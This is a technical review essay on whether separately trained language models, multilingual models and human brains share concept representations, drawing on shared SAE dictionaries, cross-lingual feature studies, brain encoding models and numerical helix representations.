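Even random networks carry traces of individual words, and training a shared dictionary on such networks would show how much agreement those traces can produce. The traces probably don't explain all the agreement, because fewer than 2% of the latents in SharedSAE responded to only a single token. Ognev and colleagues also searched for latents in 13 families of concepts and kept only those that passed in all four models. Six did, including one for hedging words such as "perhaps" and one for negative feeling in general, which responded strongly to "terrible" and "harsh". A latent that broad could be mistaken for a pain feature if the controls were weak.

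Evidence that the models use the latents in the same way is weaker. Adding the same latent to different models made some of the same words more likely, with a median overlap of 0.19 among the top 30, compared with zero for mismatched latents. The overlap is low partly because the models express the same concept in different words. For example, a latent for rock layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the Chinese equivalent in Qwen. In steering tests, latents for topics such as geology moved all four models towards the topic, but latents for month names and large quantities never had the intended effect in any of them.

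### A shared space for activations

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, August 2026) reverses the order by first translating several models' activations into a shared space and then training an ordinary SAE there. Each model has its own linear map into the space and another back out, and all the models share two small networks that do the rest of the translation. The maps and networks are trained to accurately reconstruct both a model's own activations and those of the other models. Training also moves the points that different models produce for the same text closer together and the points for different texts farther apart.

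They trained the space on four models and attached OLMo-2-7B afterwards without changing anything else. The SAE has 32,768 latents, 32 of them active at a time, and receives no information about which model a point came from. To compare two models on the same text, Kim and colleagues divided the number of latents active in both by the number active in at least one, a score called Jaccard overlap. If two sets of 32 have 24 latents in common, they contain 32 + 32 − 24 = 40 different latents, so the overlap is

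$$\frac{24}{40} = 0.6$$

The average overlap was between 0.59 and 0.61 for every pair of models, including pairs with OLMo, whose activations were not in the SAE's training data. Random sets would score about 0.001. Latent 19604, which responds to cardinal numbers such as "two" and "three", has an overlap of 0.85. Another latent, which responds to nationalities including "Pakistani", "Swedish" and "Egyptian", has an overlap of 0.82.

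These scores are weaker evidence about the models than they seem. Training had already moved the models' points for the same text so close together that researchers could nearly always use one model's point to find another's. Any SAE would tend to activate similar latents for such points. The cardinal-number latent shows that all five models carry information about number words in a form that a common code can represent, but not that any of them has a single feature for cardinal numbers.

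Kim and colleagues' results cover only models that had already passed a compatibility test. They tested whether a linear map from each candidate's activations to those of a Llama model could identify the matching text among 4,096. The models they kept scored at least 90%, while the ones they rejected scored 5% or less. The rejected models might have passed at another layer or with a nonlinear map.

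A functional test gives stronger evidence that the translation preserves information models can use. Kim and colleagues took an activation from halfway through one model, translated it, and ran the result through the upper half of another model. The combination predicted the same next token as the second model alone in 72% to 88% of cases, which was 7.5 to 27 percentage points more often than the two original models' predictions matched.

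### A dictionary researchers can build and one networks contain

These studies establish that researchers can build a common dictionary for several language models with little loss of accuracy, but not that each network already contains that dictionary. The seed results are the main reason to doubt that it does. If many dictionaries can rebuild one network's activations about equally well, joint training can pick, for each network, one that happens to agree with the others.

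Some of SharedSAE's own results support this. When Ognev and colleagues trained two SAEs separately on Qwen3 with different seeds, the median correlation between matched latents was 0.77. With joint training, the shared latents of four different models reached 0.785. It is hard to explain why the correlation was slightly higher across different models than within one model unless joint training supplied some of the agreement. But separately trained SAEs for different models reached only 0.45 in the same comparison, so the seed probably doesn't explain all the disagreement between models.

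A shared dictionary can fit a network that doesn't use the dictionary's features. Suppose network A stores the strengths of pain and sadness separately. Network B stores their sum, which measures how unpleasant things are, and pain minus sadness, which measures how bodily the trouble is. For a text with pain at 3 and sadness at 1, A has (3, 1) and B has (4, 2). Adding half of B's difference to half of its sum recovers the pain value, 3, and subtracting it recovers the sadness value, 1. A dictionary with latents for pain and sadness would therefore reconstruct both networks' values perfectly, even if every later layer of B used only the sum and the difference. A linguist who describes two languages with a single list of semantic markers also has to ask whether speakers represent meanings with those markers.

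Joint training also tends to hide differences, because a latent that helps only one model contributes little to cross-reconstruction and so is less likely to enter the dictionary. Ognev and colleagues examined the latents that looked most specific to one model and found that only 24, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in just one model. But other model-specific features could lie in the variance that the shared dictionary doesn't explain, about a fifth of the total.

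Researchers could check the results of separate and joint training against each other. For example, they could take a latent from a shared dictionary and look for it in several SAEs trained separately on each model with different seeds. If a pain latent kept reappearing in every model and had similar effects when researchers changed it, that would be much better evidence of a shared feature than a high correlation in a dictionary built to be shared.

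## Comparisons across languages, images and human brains

A semantic marker has to work in every language, so a pain feature that responds to the English word "pain" should also respond to the French "douleur". Such a feature is easiest to look for in a single model that has learned both languages.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a prompt asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Anthropic's researchers used a cross-layer transcoder to trace which features led to the answer. A cross-layer transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to imitate what the MLPs compute instead of reconstructing an activation. Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers called multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 influenced the answer enough to stay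 in the simplified diagram for every language.

The researchers also replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat produced the opposite of "hot" in each language, and replacing the features that detect the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The synonym result calls for some caution because those features had to be set to six times their normal strength, but disrupting the model would be unlikely on its own to produce the right French or Chinese word.

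A broader test used paragraphs on many topics, which Claude had translated into French and Chinese. The researchers recorded every feature active anywhere in each paragraph and calculated the Jaccard overlap between the versions, with unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. In the first and last layers, most features were specific to one language. In the middle layers, translations shared many more features. This overlap was greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and English or French.

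This overlap grows with the length of the text, which could mean that longer texts activate more features by accident. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested this by comparing single sentences from English paragraphs with their French translations. The last sentences shared more features than the first, even though they were not longer on average. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences shared fewer features than the first. The model therefore seems to build a fuller shared representation as it processes more of the text.

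### Whether the common code is English

A feature shared across languages might still represent an English word rather than a language-independent concept. For example, the model could translate "petit" into "small", find the opposite in English, and translate the result back into French.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, looked for signs that models pass through English when writing in other languages. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's output step to an earlier activation to see which word the model would choose if it stopped there. As Llama 3.1 wrote a French sentence about a boat, "water" appeared in the middle layers before the model wrote "eau". They had each of four models write 720 sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in this way. In Mandarin, it appeared for 41% of words in Aya, the model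 with the most training languages, and for 71% in Gemma 2, the one with the fewest. Nouns and verbs often passed through English, but words such as "the" seldom did in Aya and Llama.

However, the lens can only output words. An activation could represent water in no particular language, and the lens would still return "water" if the vector for the English word were the closest. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) suggests on similar grounds that the internal common language may consist of concepts rather than English words. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models without any English and found the same shared structure, so the structure doesn't depend on English.

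Schut and colleagues' steering result is stronger evidence against language-neutral concepts. Steering vectors built from English sentences were better at making a model write about a given topic in French or German than vectors built from sentences in the target language. If the concepts were language-neutral, both kinds of vector should work equally well, unless the models understand English sentences better and so produce cleaner vectors from them. Anthropic concluded that Haiku's features are multilingual but have stronger direct connections to English output words, which makes English the default.

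In November 2026, Qian and Scherrer's *Language Defaults Before Content* mapped where a model determines the content of its output and where it determines the language. They started from sentences that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to English. They copied the activation at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied it from a prompt about a different sentence. If copying from either sentence helps, the activation carries something general, such as the output language, but if only the right sentence helps, it carries content.

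In Gemma 3, copying an activation from a prompt that asked for English switched the output to English from about layer 16, whichever sentence the activation came from. From layer 17, the translation also improved if the activation came from the right sentence and got worse if it came from a wrong one. Other target languages took effect only at much later layers. Two other models showed these effects in the same order.

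| Model | Layers | English default | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Content also took effect at layer 17 in a reading test. The test used questions that Gemma had answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Copying the activation from the correctly answered version into the other gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying an activation from a different question left accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing.

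These experiments show that content can pass from a prompt in one language to a prompt in another, but they don't show that the content is neutral between languages. In the Kashmiri example, both prompts called for output in English, so the activation may have carried the opening words of the English translation. In the reading test, the activation may have carried the letter of the answer.

Qian and Scherrer also tried to switch Gemma's outputs to English by changing the SAE latents they had linked to the languages. Between 0% and 5% of outputs were then in English, compared with 76% to 97% when they copied whole activations. A comparison based only on latents could therefore miss a signal that determines which language the model writes in.

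### One translation model and 135 languages

Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, covered far more languages, using a small version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model. He took the words for 101 basic concepts, such as "water", "tree" and "night", in 135 languages and recorded the activations of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the source text. He then split the activation for concept $c$ in language $g$ into four parts:

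$$e_{c,g} = \bar{e} + \mu_c + s_g + \epsilon_{c,g}$$

Here $\bar{e}$ is the average of all activations, $\mu_c$ is what a concept adds in every language, $s_g$ is what a language adds to every concept, and $\epsilon_{c,g}$ is the remainder.

An invented example shows why the language part matters. In this example, "water" and "stone" are at (4, 0) and (0, 0) in English and at (4, 10) and (0, 10) in Swahili, so English "water" is closer to English "stone" than to its Swahili translation. The averages are (2, 0) for English and (2, 10) for Swahili. Subtracting each language's average from its words puts both words for water at (2, 0) and both words for stone at (−2, 0).

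Mathewson found a similar result in NLLB-200. He divided the average distance between different concepts by the average distance between translations of the same concept. For words on their own, the ratio was 1.15, only slightly above the 1.01 he got by shuffling the concept labels. After he subtracted each language's average representation, it rose to 2.46. When he compared translations only between languages with different scripts, the ratio was 2.60, so shared spelling can't explain the result.

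He also placed each word in the English sentence "I saw a … near the river." The table shows how much of the variation each part explained.

| Input | Concept | Language | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 44.7% | 25.7% | 29.6% |
| Word in an English sentence | 64.4% | 3.8% | 31.8% |

Placing the words in an English sentence makes the languages look more alike than they are, so testing the words in isolation is fairer. With or without the sentence, almost a third of the variation is specific to particular words in particular languages, and a universal marker would not capture it.

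Agreement between translations ranged from an average cosine of 0.91 for "night" to 0.12 for "louse". Words for people agreed best and pronouns worst. Among languages that use the Latin alphabet, similar spelling explained only about 1% of these differences. Spelling did matter for modern loanwords such as "coffee" and "internet", which agreed better than the basic words. Some scores are probably low because "bark", "lie" and "fly" in the English list each have two meanings.

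One of Mathewson's controls applies to any claim that the step from "man" to "woman" is the same in every language. Subtracting one activation from another within a language cancels $s_g$, and if the two concepts are also far apart, the step between them will point in much the same direction in every language, whatever the concepts are. Steps between unrelated concepts, such as "tree" and "red", had an average agreement of 0.86, compared with 0.82 for related pairs. Related pairs agreed more only after he corrected for the distance between concepts.

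### Models that each learned one language

NLLB-200 was likely to develop a representation space shared across its languages, because it was trained to translate between any two of them. Training pushes a general language model in the same direction, but less strongly. All its languages use the same weights, so representing French and Chinese with one feature leaves capacity for other features. Its training text also contains translations and bilingual pages. If speakers of two languages categorized aches and pains differently, such a model might still represent them with compromise categories that neither group uses.

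Translated test material may also inflate the measured overlap between languages. Claude's French version of an English paragraph keeps the original's order and emphasis, while a paragraph that a French writer wrote independently on the same topic might share fewer features with the English one.

Separate models, each trained on a single language, would be better evidence because they share no weights and are trained without information about which sentences correspond across languages. *Extended Abstract for "Linguistic Universals"* (Zhou and Salhan, 2025) proposes training such models with the same design and budget, training an SAE on each, and pairing latents across models by how their activity correlates.

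The results that followed compare whole activations, not latents. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) took small models in nine languages, gave each pair translations of the same sentences, and compared their activations using centered kernel alignment (CKA). The average score at the last layer was 0.78, compared with 0.17 with the sentences shuffled. The English-German pair scored 0.82 and the Chinese-Arabic pair 0.64, and languages with similar grammar generally scored higher. Scores were also higher for models with more training data. Five larger models from different research groups averaged 0.71, compared with 0.18 for shuffled sentences.

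Zhou and colleagues then looked for a single rotation that would map one model's activations onto another's. They fitted it on about 4,000 translated sentences per language pair and tested it on roughly 1,000 others. The rotated activation was closest to that of the correct translation 89% of the time, compared with 0.2% without rotation. Because a rotation leaves every distance unchanged, this result supports Churchland more than the weak agreement between distances in Lan and colleagues' matched latents does. But the fit was far from exact, and a CKA of 0.78 means that the two models' activations are still arranged somewhat differently.

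Their third experiment tested whether the second model could use the transferred activations. They gave the English model the text "The capital of France is", rotated its activation at "France", and inserted the result into the German model at the name of a different country. In 85% of cases, the German model then gave the capital of the inserted country, Paris in this example, a higher probability than before. Across five target languages, this figure ranged from 66% to 85%. It was 76% to 98% when they inserted the target model's own activation for the inserted country, and about 50% when they inserted random activations.

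The score is more lenient than Zhou and colleagues suggest when they describe this as flipping the prediction. A rise in the probability of "Paris" from 1% to 2% would count as a success even if the German model still answered "Madrid". The result does show that information about countries survives the transfer in a form the receiving model can use.

Hidden bilingual data probably doesn't explain the agreement, since a check of the training text found at most 0.1% English in the other languages' collections. However, the check only identifies the language of a text, so it would not detect German text translated from English. More importantly, the evidence doesn't show whether individual features match. Models could be highly similar overall even if one lacked a pain feature, and the insertion test covered facts such as capitals. The comparison of latents that Zhou and Salhan proposed would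 therefore still add new evidence.

### Pictures, sounds and words

The idea that a single unit can respond to both a thing and its name came from neuroscience. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from single neurons in epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted in their brains for medical reasons. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Researchers now call such neurons concept cells.

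In 2021, OpenAI researchers described similar neurons in CLIP, which consists of one network for pictures and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. One neuron in the picture network responded to photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and pictures of the written word "spider". The researchers could make CLIP classify an apple as an iPod by sticking a label reading "iPod" on it. A feature that responds to both a thing and its name may therefore fail to distinguish them, and a feature that responds to both pictures of wounds and the word "pain" would still be about depictions of pain.

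In many current models, pictures and text enter the same residual stream, so one direction can be active on both. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, is active on text about the bridge and on pictures of it. Its SAE was trained only on text, so the link to pictures must have come from the model, which was presumably trained on pictures accompanied by text.

Sound gives similar results. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) used a lens to read words from a model's middle layers while it processed recordings. For music clips, the lens produced the word for music in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian, although the prompts were in English. Across 948 clips, 52.6% of the top words were English and 38.5% were Chinese. The Chinese word for music ranked first on 30% of music clips but only 6% of other clips, so a general bias in the lens toward that word can't fully explain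 the result.

In each of these cases, a single system learned to connect its inputs. Separately trained image and text networks are a more independent test, but the evidence from them is mostly overall similarity scores.

### Predicting brain activity across languages

Human brains are independent of each other in a way that the languages of one model are not. To compare them, researchers use an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from a network's activations. If $x_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th number in the network's activation for the words at time $t$, the predicted activity is

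$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_i w_i\, x_{t,i}$$

Researchers choose the weights $w_i$ to fit one set of brain recordings and test them on another.

In November 2026, *Nature Neuroscience* published a study that used multilingual models to predict brain responses to 21 languages. De Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues (2025) had outlined its design in a conference abstract, *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages*. In the first part, speakers of 12 languages listened to a passage in their native language during functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. The researchers used activations from 20 multilingual models to predict average activity in the left hemisphere's language network. They fitted the prediction weights on 11 languages and tested them on the twelfth.

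In the second part, they fitted the weights on the first set of recordings and on older recordings of people reading or hearing English. They then predicted new recordings from speakers of nine more languages. The predictions were better than chance in both parts, even across language families.

Frontier's *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain* (2026) reports that the preprint had two or three participants per language. The average correlation between predicted and actual brain activity was about 0.23 when the weights came from the same language and about 0.22 when they came from other languages.

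A correlation of 0.23 corresponds to about 5% of the variance, although much of an MRI signal is noise that no model could predict. The small gap between 0.23 and 0.22 suggests that most of what these models can predict is common to the languages. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the weights for an unseen language came from recordings in many languages instead of one.

De Varda and colleagues think the common part is meaning. They found that word length and frequency did not account for the transfer, and they found no evidence that similarities in grammar or sound did. Transfer also worked best with models that gave translations similar activations, as we would expect if both the models and the brains respond to meaning. But this result also means that the network supplies part of the common code. If a model gave Tamil and English sentences unrelated activations, weights fitted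 on English would fail on Tamil even if Tamil and English speakers had identical brain responses.

A neural network's features can predict brain activity well even if the brain doesn't have the same features. For example, a brain region might respond to how emotional a passage is, while the neural network has separate features for pain, joy and grief. The sum of those three features could predict the region's activity perfectly, even though the region doesn't distinguish pain from joy. Averaging activity over the brain's whole language network makes this problem worse, because it leaves a single number at each moment, which can't show whether different concepts produce different patterns.

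Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) worked at a finer scale in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, predicting activity in each small volume of the brain separately. Native speakers of English, Chinese and French heard the same story in their own languages. Weights fitted on one group predicted activity in the others, both in language areas and in regions that follow the meaning of longer passages. Language models trained on different languages also had similar activations, especially in the middle layers. Since everyone heard the same story, the common signal could reflect its events and mood as well as the meanings of its words.

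Studies of bilingual people suggest that the brain represents meaning similarly, but not identically, in two languages. The Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026) reports that English–Chinese bilinguals represent meaning in largely the same way when they read in either language, with systematic finer differences. Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages* describes a study that recorded individual neurons in the hippocampus of four English–Spanish bilinguals. According to Rice University's article on the same study, *How do bilingual brains navigate between languages?*, the relations between concepts were similar in the two languages, but the brain did not use identical neurons for both.

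Laakso and Cottrell measured this kind of similarity, in which the distances between representations match but individual units need not. If it holds more widely, searching for one neuron per concept would miss what the languages have in common. But a bilingual brain, like a multilingual model, learned both languages with one set of connections, so we can't tell from these recordings whether two people who each speak only one language would match as well.

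## Number: a case with strong evidence of convergence

Numbers are better suited to comparing networks than most concepts, because many languages share the digits 0 to 9 and arithmetic determines which answers are right. The latent for cardinal numbers shared by five language models is active on both "two" and "three", so it marks only that a text contains a number. A network that adds 37 and 25 must also represent which numbers they are.

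### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add whole numbers from 0 to 99. In all three models, the activation at a number has a component that grows steadily with the number's size. It also has circular components, which work like the hands of a clock. A hand with period 10 goes round once every ten numbers, so it points the same way for 7, 17 and 27. The activation for the number $a$ is approximately

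$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

The periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. $C$ is a table of weights, fitted to the model's activations, that turns the nine values in brackets into a vector in activation space. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark also call their version with four circles a helix.

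The table gives the size component and the four angles for three numbers.

| Number | Size | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 25.2° |
| 37 | 37 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 133.2° |
| 38 | 38 | 0° | 216° | 288° | 136.8° |

The numbers 7 and 37 have the same position on the period-10 circle, with a cosine of −0.31 and a sine of −0.95. They differ in size and in position on the period-100 circle. The number 38 is close to 37 in size and on the period-100 circle, but not on the other circles.

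Circles make addition easy because adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 37 + 25, the period-10 angles are 252° and 180°, which add up to 432°, or one full turn and 72°. That is the angle for 2, the last digit of 62. The period-100 angles, 133.2° and 90°, add up to 223.2°, which is the angle for 62 itself.

### Interventions on addition

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it sums such as 12 + 25. They replaced the activation at "12" with the helix formula's approximation for 37 and measured how far the score of "62", the answer to 37 + 25, rose. For comparison, they inserted the actual activation for 37 and two other approximations of it, one from the nine directions in which the activations varied most and one from a polynomial with nine terms. The table shows the largest rise at any layer, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts.

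| Inserted at the first number | $a + b$ | $a - 23$ | $a \div 5$, rounded down | $a \times 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 8.34 | 7.45 | 5.48 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| Nine strongest directions | 6.13 | 6.16 | 5.24 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.55 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it would fit any data. Removing the helix's directions from the activation damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation. The helix did worse than the nine strongest directions on division and multiplication, which suggests that the model also represents numbers in some other way.

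In GPT-J, attention steps, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the angles. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, intervened on separate circles for the units, tens and hundreds digits. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversed the circular component for one digit, which should shift that digit by 5. Reversing the tens component, for example, should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, compared with 0.1% expected from inserting a random number, and about half of its answers were close. But they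 also multiplied the reversed component by 19, so the change was much larger than ordinary differences between numbers.

### Agreement between separately trained models

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. They measured the distances between numbers in each model's embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, and correlated these distances across models, as Laakso and Cottrell did for colours. As a control, they did the same for 1,000 random word pieces shared by all the models. In every pair of models, the distances correlated more strongly for numbers than for word pieces. The correlations for numbers were high both within and between families, although some models, especially from the Phi family, matched the others less well.

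Štefánik and colleagues also ranked the periodic components of the number embeddings by strength. The 63 strongest were the same in all eight models, which was not true of the word pieces. They chose 63 because it was the largest number at which agreement was perfect, so the exact figure means little. Beyond about 250 components, the models agreed more on the word pieces than on the numbers.

The same kind of structure continues inside the models. Štefánik and colleagues trained probes based on sine waves to read numbers from ordinary sentences about subjects such as cooking and medicine. The probes were usually more than 90% accurate on numbers left out of their training, except in some first and last layers. When a model got a calculation wrong, the researchers pushed its activations towards the pattern for the right answer. This corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42%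 of division errors, depending on the layer.

Random word pieces are a fairly weak control, however. Unlike word pieces, numbers form a regular series with repeating digits. People also write some numbers more often than others, and these differences in frequency could produce a shared pattern without any arithmetic.

### Shared peaks and readable remainders

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, tested what such a pattern implies. They measured its strength with a Fourier transform. If $v(n)$ is the embedding of the number $n$ and there are $N$ numbers, the component with period $T$ is

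$$F_T = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} v(n)\, e^{-2\pi i n/T}$$

For period 2, the last factor is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so $F_2$ is large if the vectors for even numbers differ on average from those for odd numbers. The power at period $T$ is the squared length of $F_T$, and a peak is a period with much more power than its neighbours.

Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including transformers, language models of other designs, and static word embeddings. The peaks appeared even when they replaced each number's embedding with the number's frequency in the training text, probably because people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 so often. But it is hard to tell from a number's frequency whether it ends in 3 or 7.

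Fu and colleagues therefore trained linear probes to read the remainder after division by $T$. For $T = 10$, the remainder is the last digit. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

With ten possible digits, an accuracy of 55% gives a kappa of 50%. A transformer trained on 10 billion tokens scored 96% for odd or even and 85% for the last digit. An LSTM is an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. One trained on the same tokens scored at chance on both tasks, although its power at period 10 was greater than the transformer's. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised the LSTM's scores to 85% for odd or even and 39% for the last digit.

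They use **spectral convergence** to mean the appearance of shared peaks, and **geometric convergence** to mean the appearance of remainders that a linear probe can read. To find out what each requires, they trained more transformers while restricting what the networks could learn from the text.

| Training condition | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers in view at once | 77.2% |
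| A context of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| Only one number in view at a time | 45.0% |
| A context of two tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers from other documents in place of the originals | 28.8% |
| Random numbers with the original frequencies | about 0% |

The peaks persisted in every condition. Frequencies alone are therefore enough for spectral convergence, while geometric convergence depends on which words and other numbers occur near each number. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives a related explanation for the circle that months form in language models. How often two months occur together in text depends only on the time between them, and the paper proves that this regularity produces a circle in word embeddings. Networks trained on similar text can thus learn the same shape without any other information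 about the calendar.

Fu and colleagues also proved that power at a period is necessary for a linear probe but not sufficient. Their proof uses embeddings with a single value. Split a number into its last digit $r$ and the remaining digits $m$, so that 37 has $r = 7$ and $m = 3$, and let

$$v(n) = A\,r + B\,m$$

The total power at period 10 and the shorter periods that divide it evenly depends only on $A$. With $A = 1$ and $B = 0.001$, the values for 7, 37 and 997 are 7, 7.003 and 7.099, so a linear probe can read the last digit perfectly. With $A = 1$ and $B = 10$, the power is the same, but $v(n)$ is $n$. The ten digits then repeat in order along a number line, which a linear probe can only cut into ten stretches, so its accuracy on the numbers from 0 to 999 can't exceed 10.9%. If the power were zero, the average embeddings for all ten digits would be the same, and the probe would have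 no difference between averages to use.

The theorem is about power, which can be present without a visible peak. A plain number line, for example, has power at every period, so nothing stands out at 10. The LSTM and the raw frequencies are evidence that a clear peak isn't sufficient either. In the LSTM, numbers with the same last digit vary so much that the ten groups overlap.

Two networks can therefore share a pattern and differ in what they can do with it. When Fu and colleagues trained two of their transformers further on addition, the one that had learned from ordinary text improved much faster than the one that had learned from random numbers. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the last-digit groups, because the second network had also missed everything else that a network can learn about numbers from text. Still, the 63 shared components are weak evidence by themselves,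 because a comparison of peaks would also have made the LSTM and the transformer look alike.

Large pretrained models pass the harder test, though. In eight models, from GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, kappa was above 98% for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. Two of the eight were Mamba models, which don't use attention. Together with the interventions on addition, these results make numbers one of the best-supported cases of a representation that separately trained networks share.

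### Number or numerals

A numeral is a written sign for a number, so "37", "thirty-seven" and "XXXVII" are different numerals for the same number. That number is odd in any notation, but its last digit depends on the base. In base ten it ends in 7, while in base eight it is written 45. The period-10 circle could therefore represent a property of the numeral rather than the number.

Several experiments support the numeral reading. Fu and colleagues trained networks only on addition, in different bases. The base-10 network learned remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, and the base-15 network learned them for 3, 5 and 15. The base-16 network learned none, although the last digit of a base-16 number is enough to tell whether the number is even. Fu and colleagues suggest that addition in base 10 or 15 splits into smaller independent problems, such as finding remainders for 2 and 5 in base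 10, while addition in base 16 does not.

The tokenizer also mattered. In six-digit base-ten addition, splitting numbers into groups of three digits led to readable remainders, but giving most numbers a single token did not. A network that adds in groups must compute each group's sum modulo 1,000 and carry the rest, which favours circular representations, whereas a network with one token per number can find other solutions. In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026), training a model towards a helix helped it learn addition when whole numbers were single tokens. The helix added little when each digit had its own token, presumably because the tokens already supplied the tens and units.

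Models also make mistakes that depend on digits. Levy and Geva found that when Llama 3 8B added a list of numbers whose sum was 833, it was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked models whether a test tube with a concentration of 685 or 791 parts per million was closer to one with 785. On such questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose the tube with the similar digits 37% of the time, but GPT-4o did so only 0.02% of the time. Embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search, often show the same tendency. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that in 19 of 24 such models, similarity between numbers followed their written form more than their value.

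Unfamiliar digits cause even larger failures. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) rewrote 336 sums in 20 other scripts, such as Devanagari and Thai. The four models' accuracy fell by about 66% to 87% on average, depending on the model, although they could translate 77% to 92% of the numerals into ordinary digits. Giving the models a table of equivalent digits helped most. If the models converted every numeral into a common representation of number before calculating, the script should matter much less. Still, a person who understands numbers well might also add badly in Thai digits they had just learned.

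Representations that carry over between notations support the number reading. Levy and Geva trained their probes on digits and tested them on the words "zero" to "fifty". At the best layer, the probes identified 69% of the numbers. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared the digits 1 to 9 with the corresponding English words. Digits and words occupied separate regions of activation space, but the numbers were arranged similarly in both. In a Qwen model trained on mathematics, one direction separated odd from even in both formats and was nearly perpendicular to the direction for size. This result can't depend on tens and units, because all nine numbers have a single digit.

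Individual neurons provide similar but weaker evidence. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports neurons that track numerical size in all 17 models tested. Some respond most to a particular number. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, their responses correlated at 0.59 to 0.70 across formats, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons.

The size component is harder to explain by digits alone. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that several models represent numbers in order along a line, with larger numbers closer together, but finds no such order for sequences of letters. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), a single probe could read the size of numbers in both decimal and scientific notation, but such probes depended on a narrow prompt format and generalised poorly.

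Remainders after division by 7 are a further test, because no single digit of a base-ten numeral reveals them. Most of the pretrained models Fu and colleagues tested scored at or near chance, but DeepSeek-V3 scored 84%. Its embeddings contain information about numbers well beyond their last digits, although nobody has shown that the model uses it.

A representation can also be about numbers even if it depends on base ten. An abacus arranges its beads in tens, but the beads stand for quantities. People's number sense also shows traces of notation. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) cites experiments in which people comparing two-digit numbers processed the tens and units separately. In Williams and colleagues' terms, base ten may shape the vehicle without being the content.

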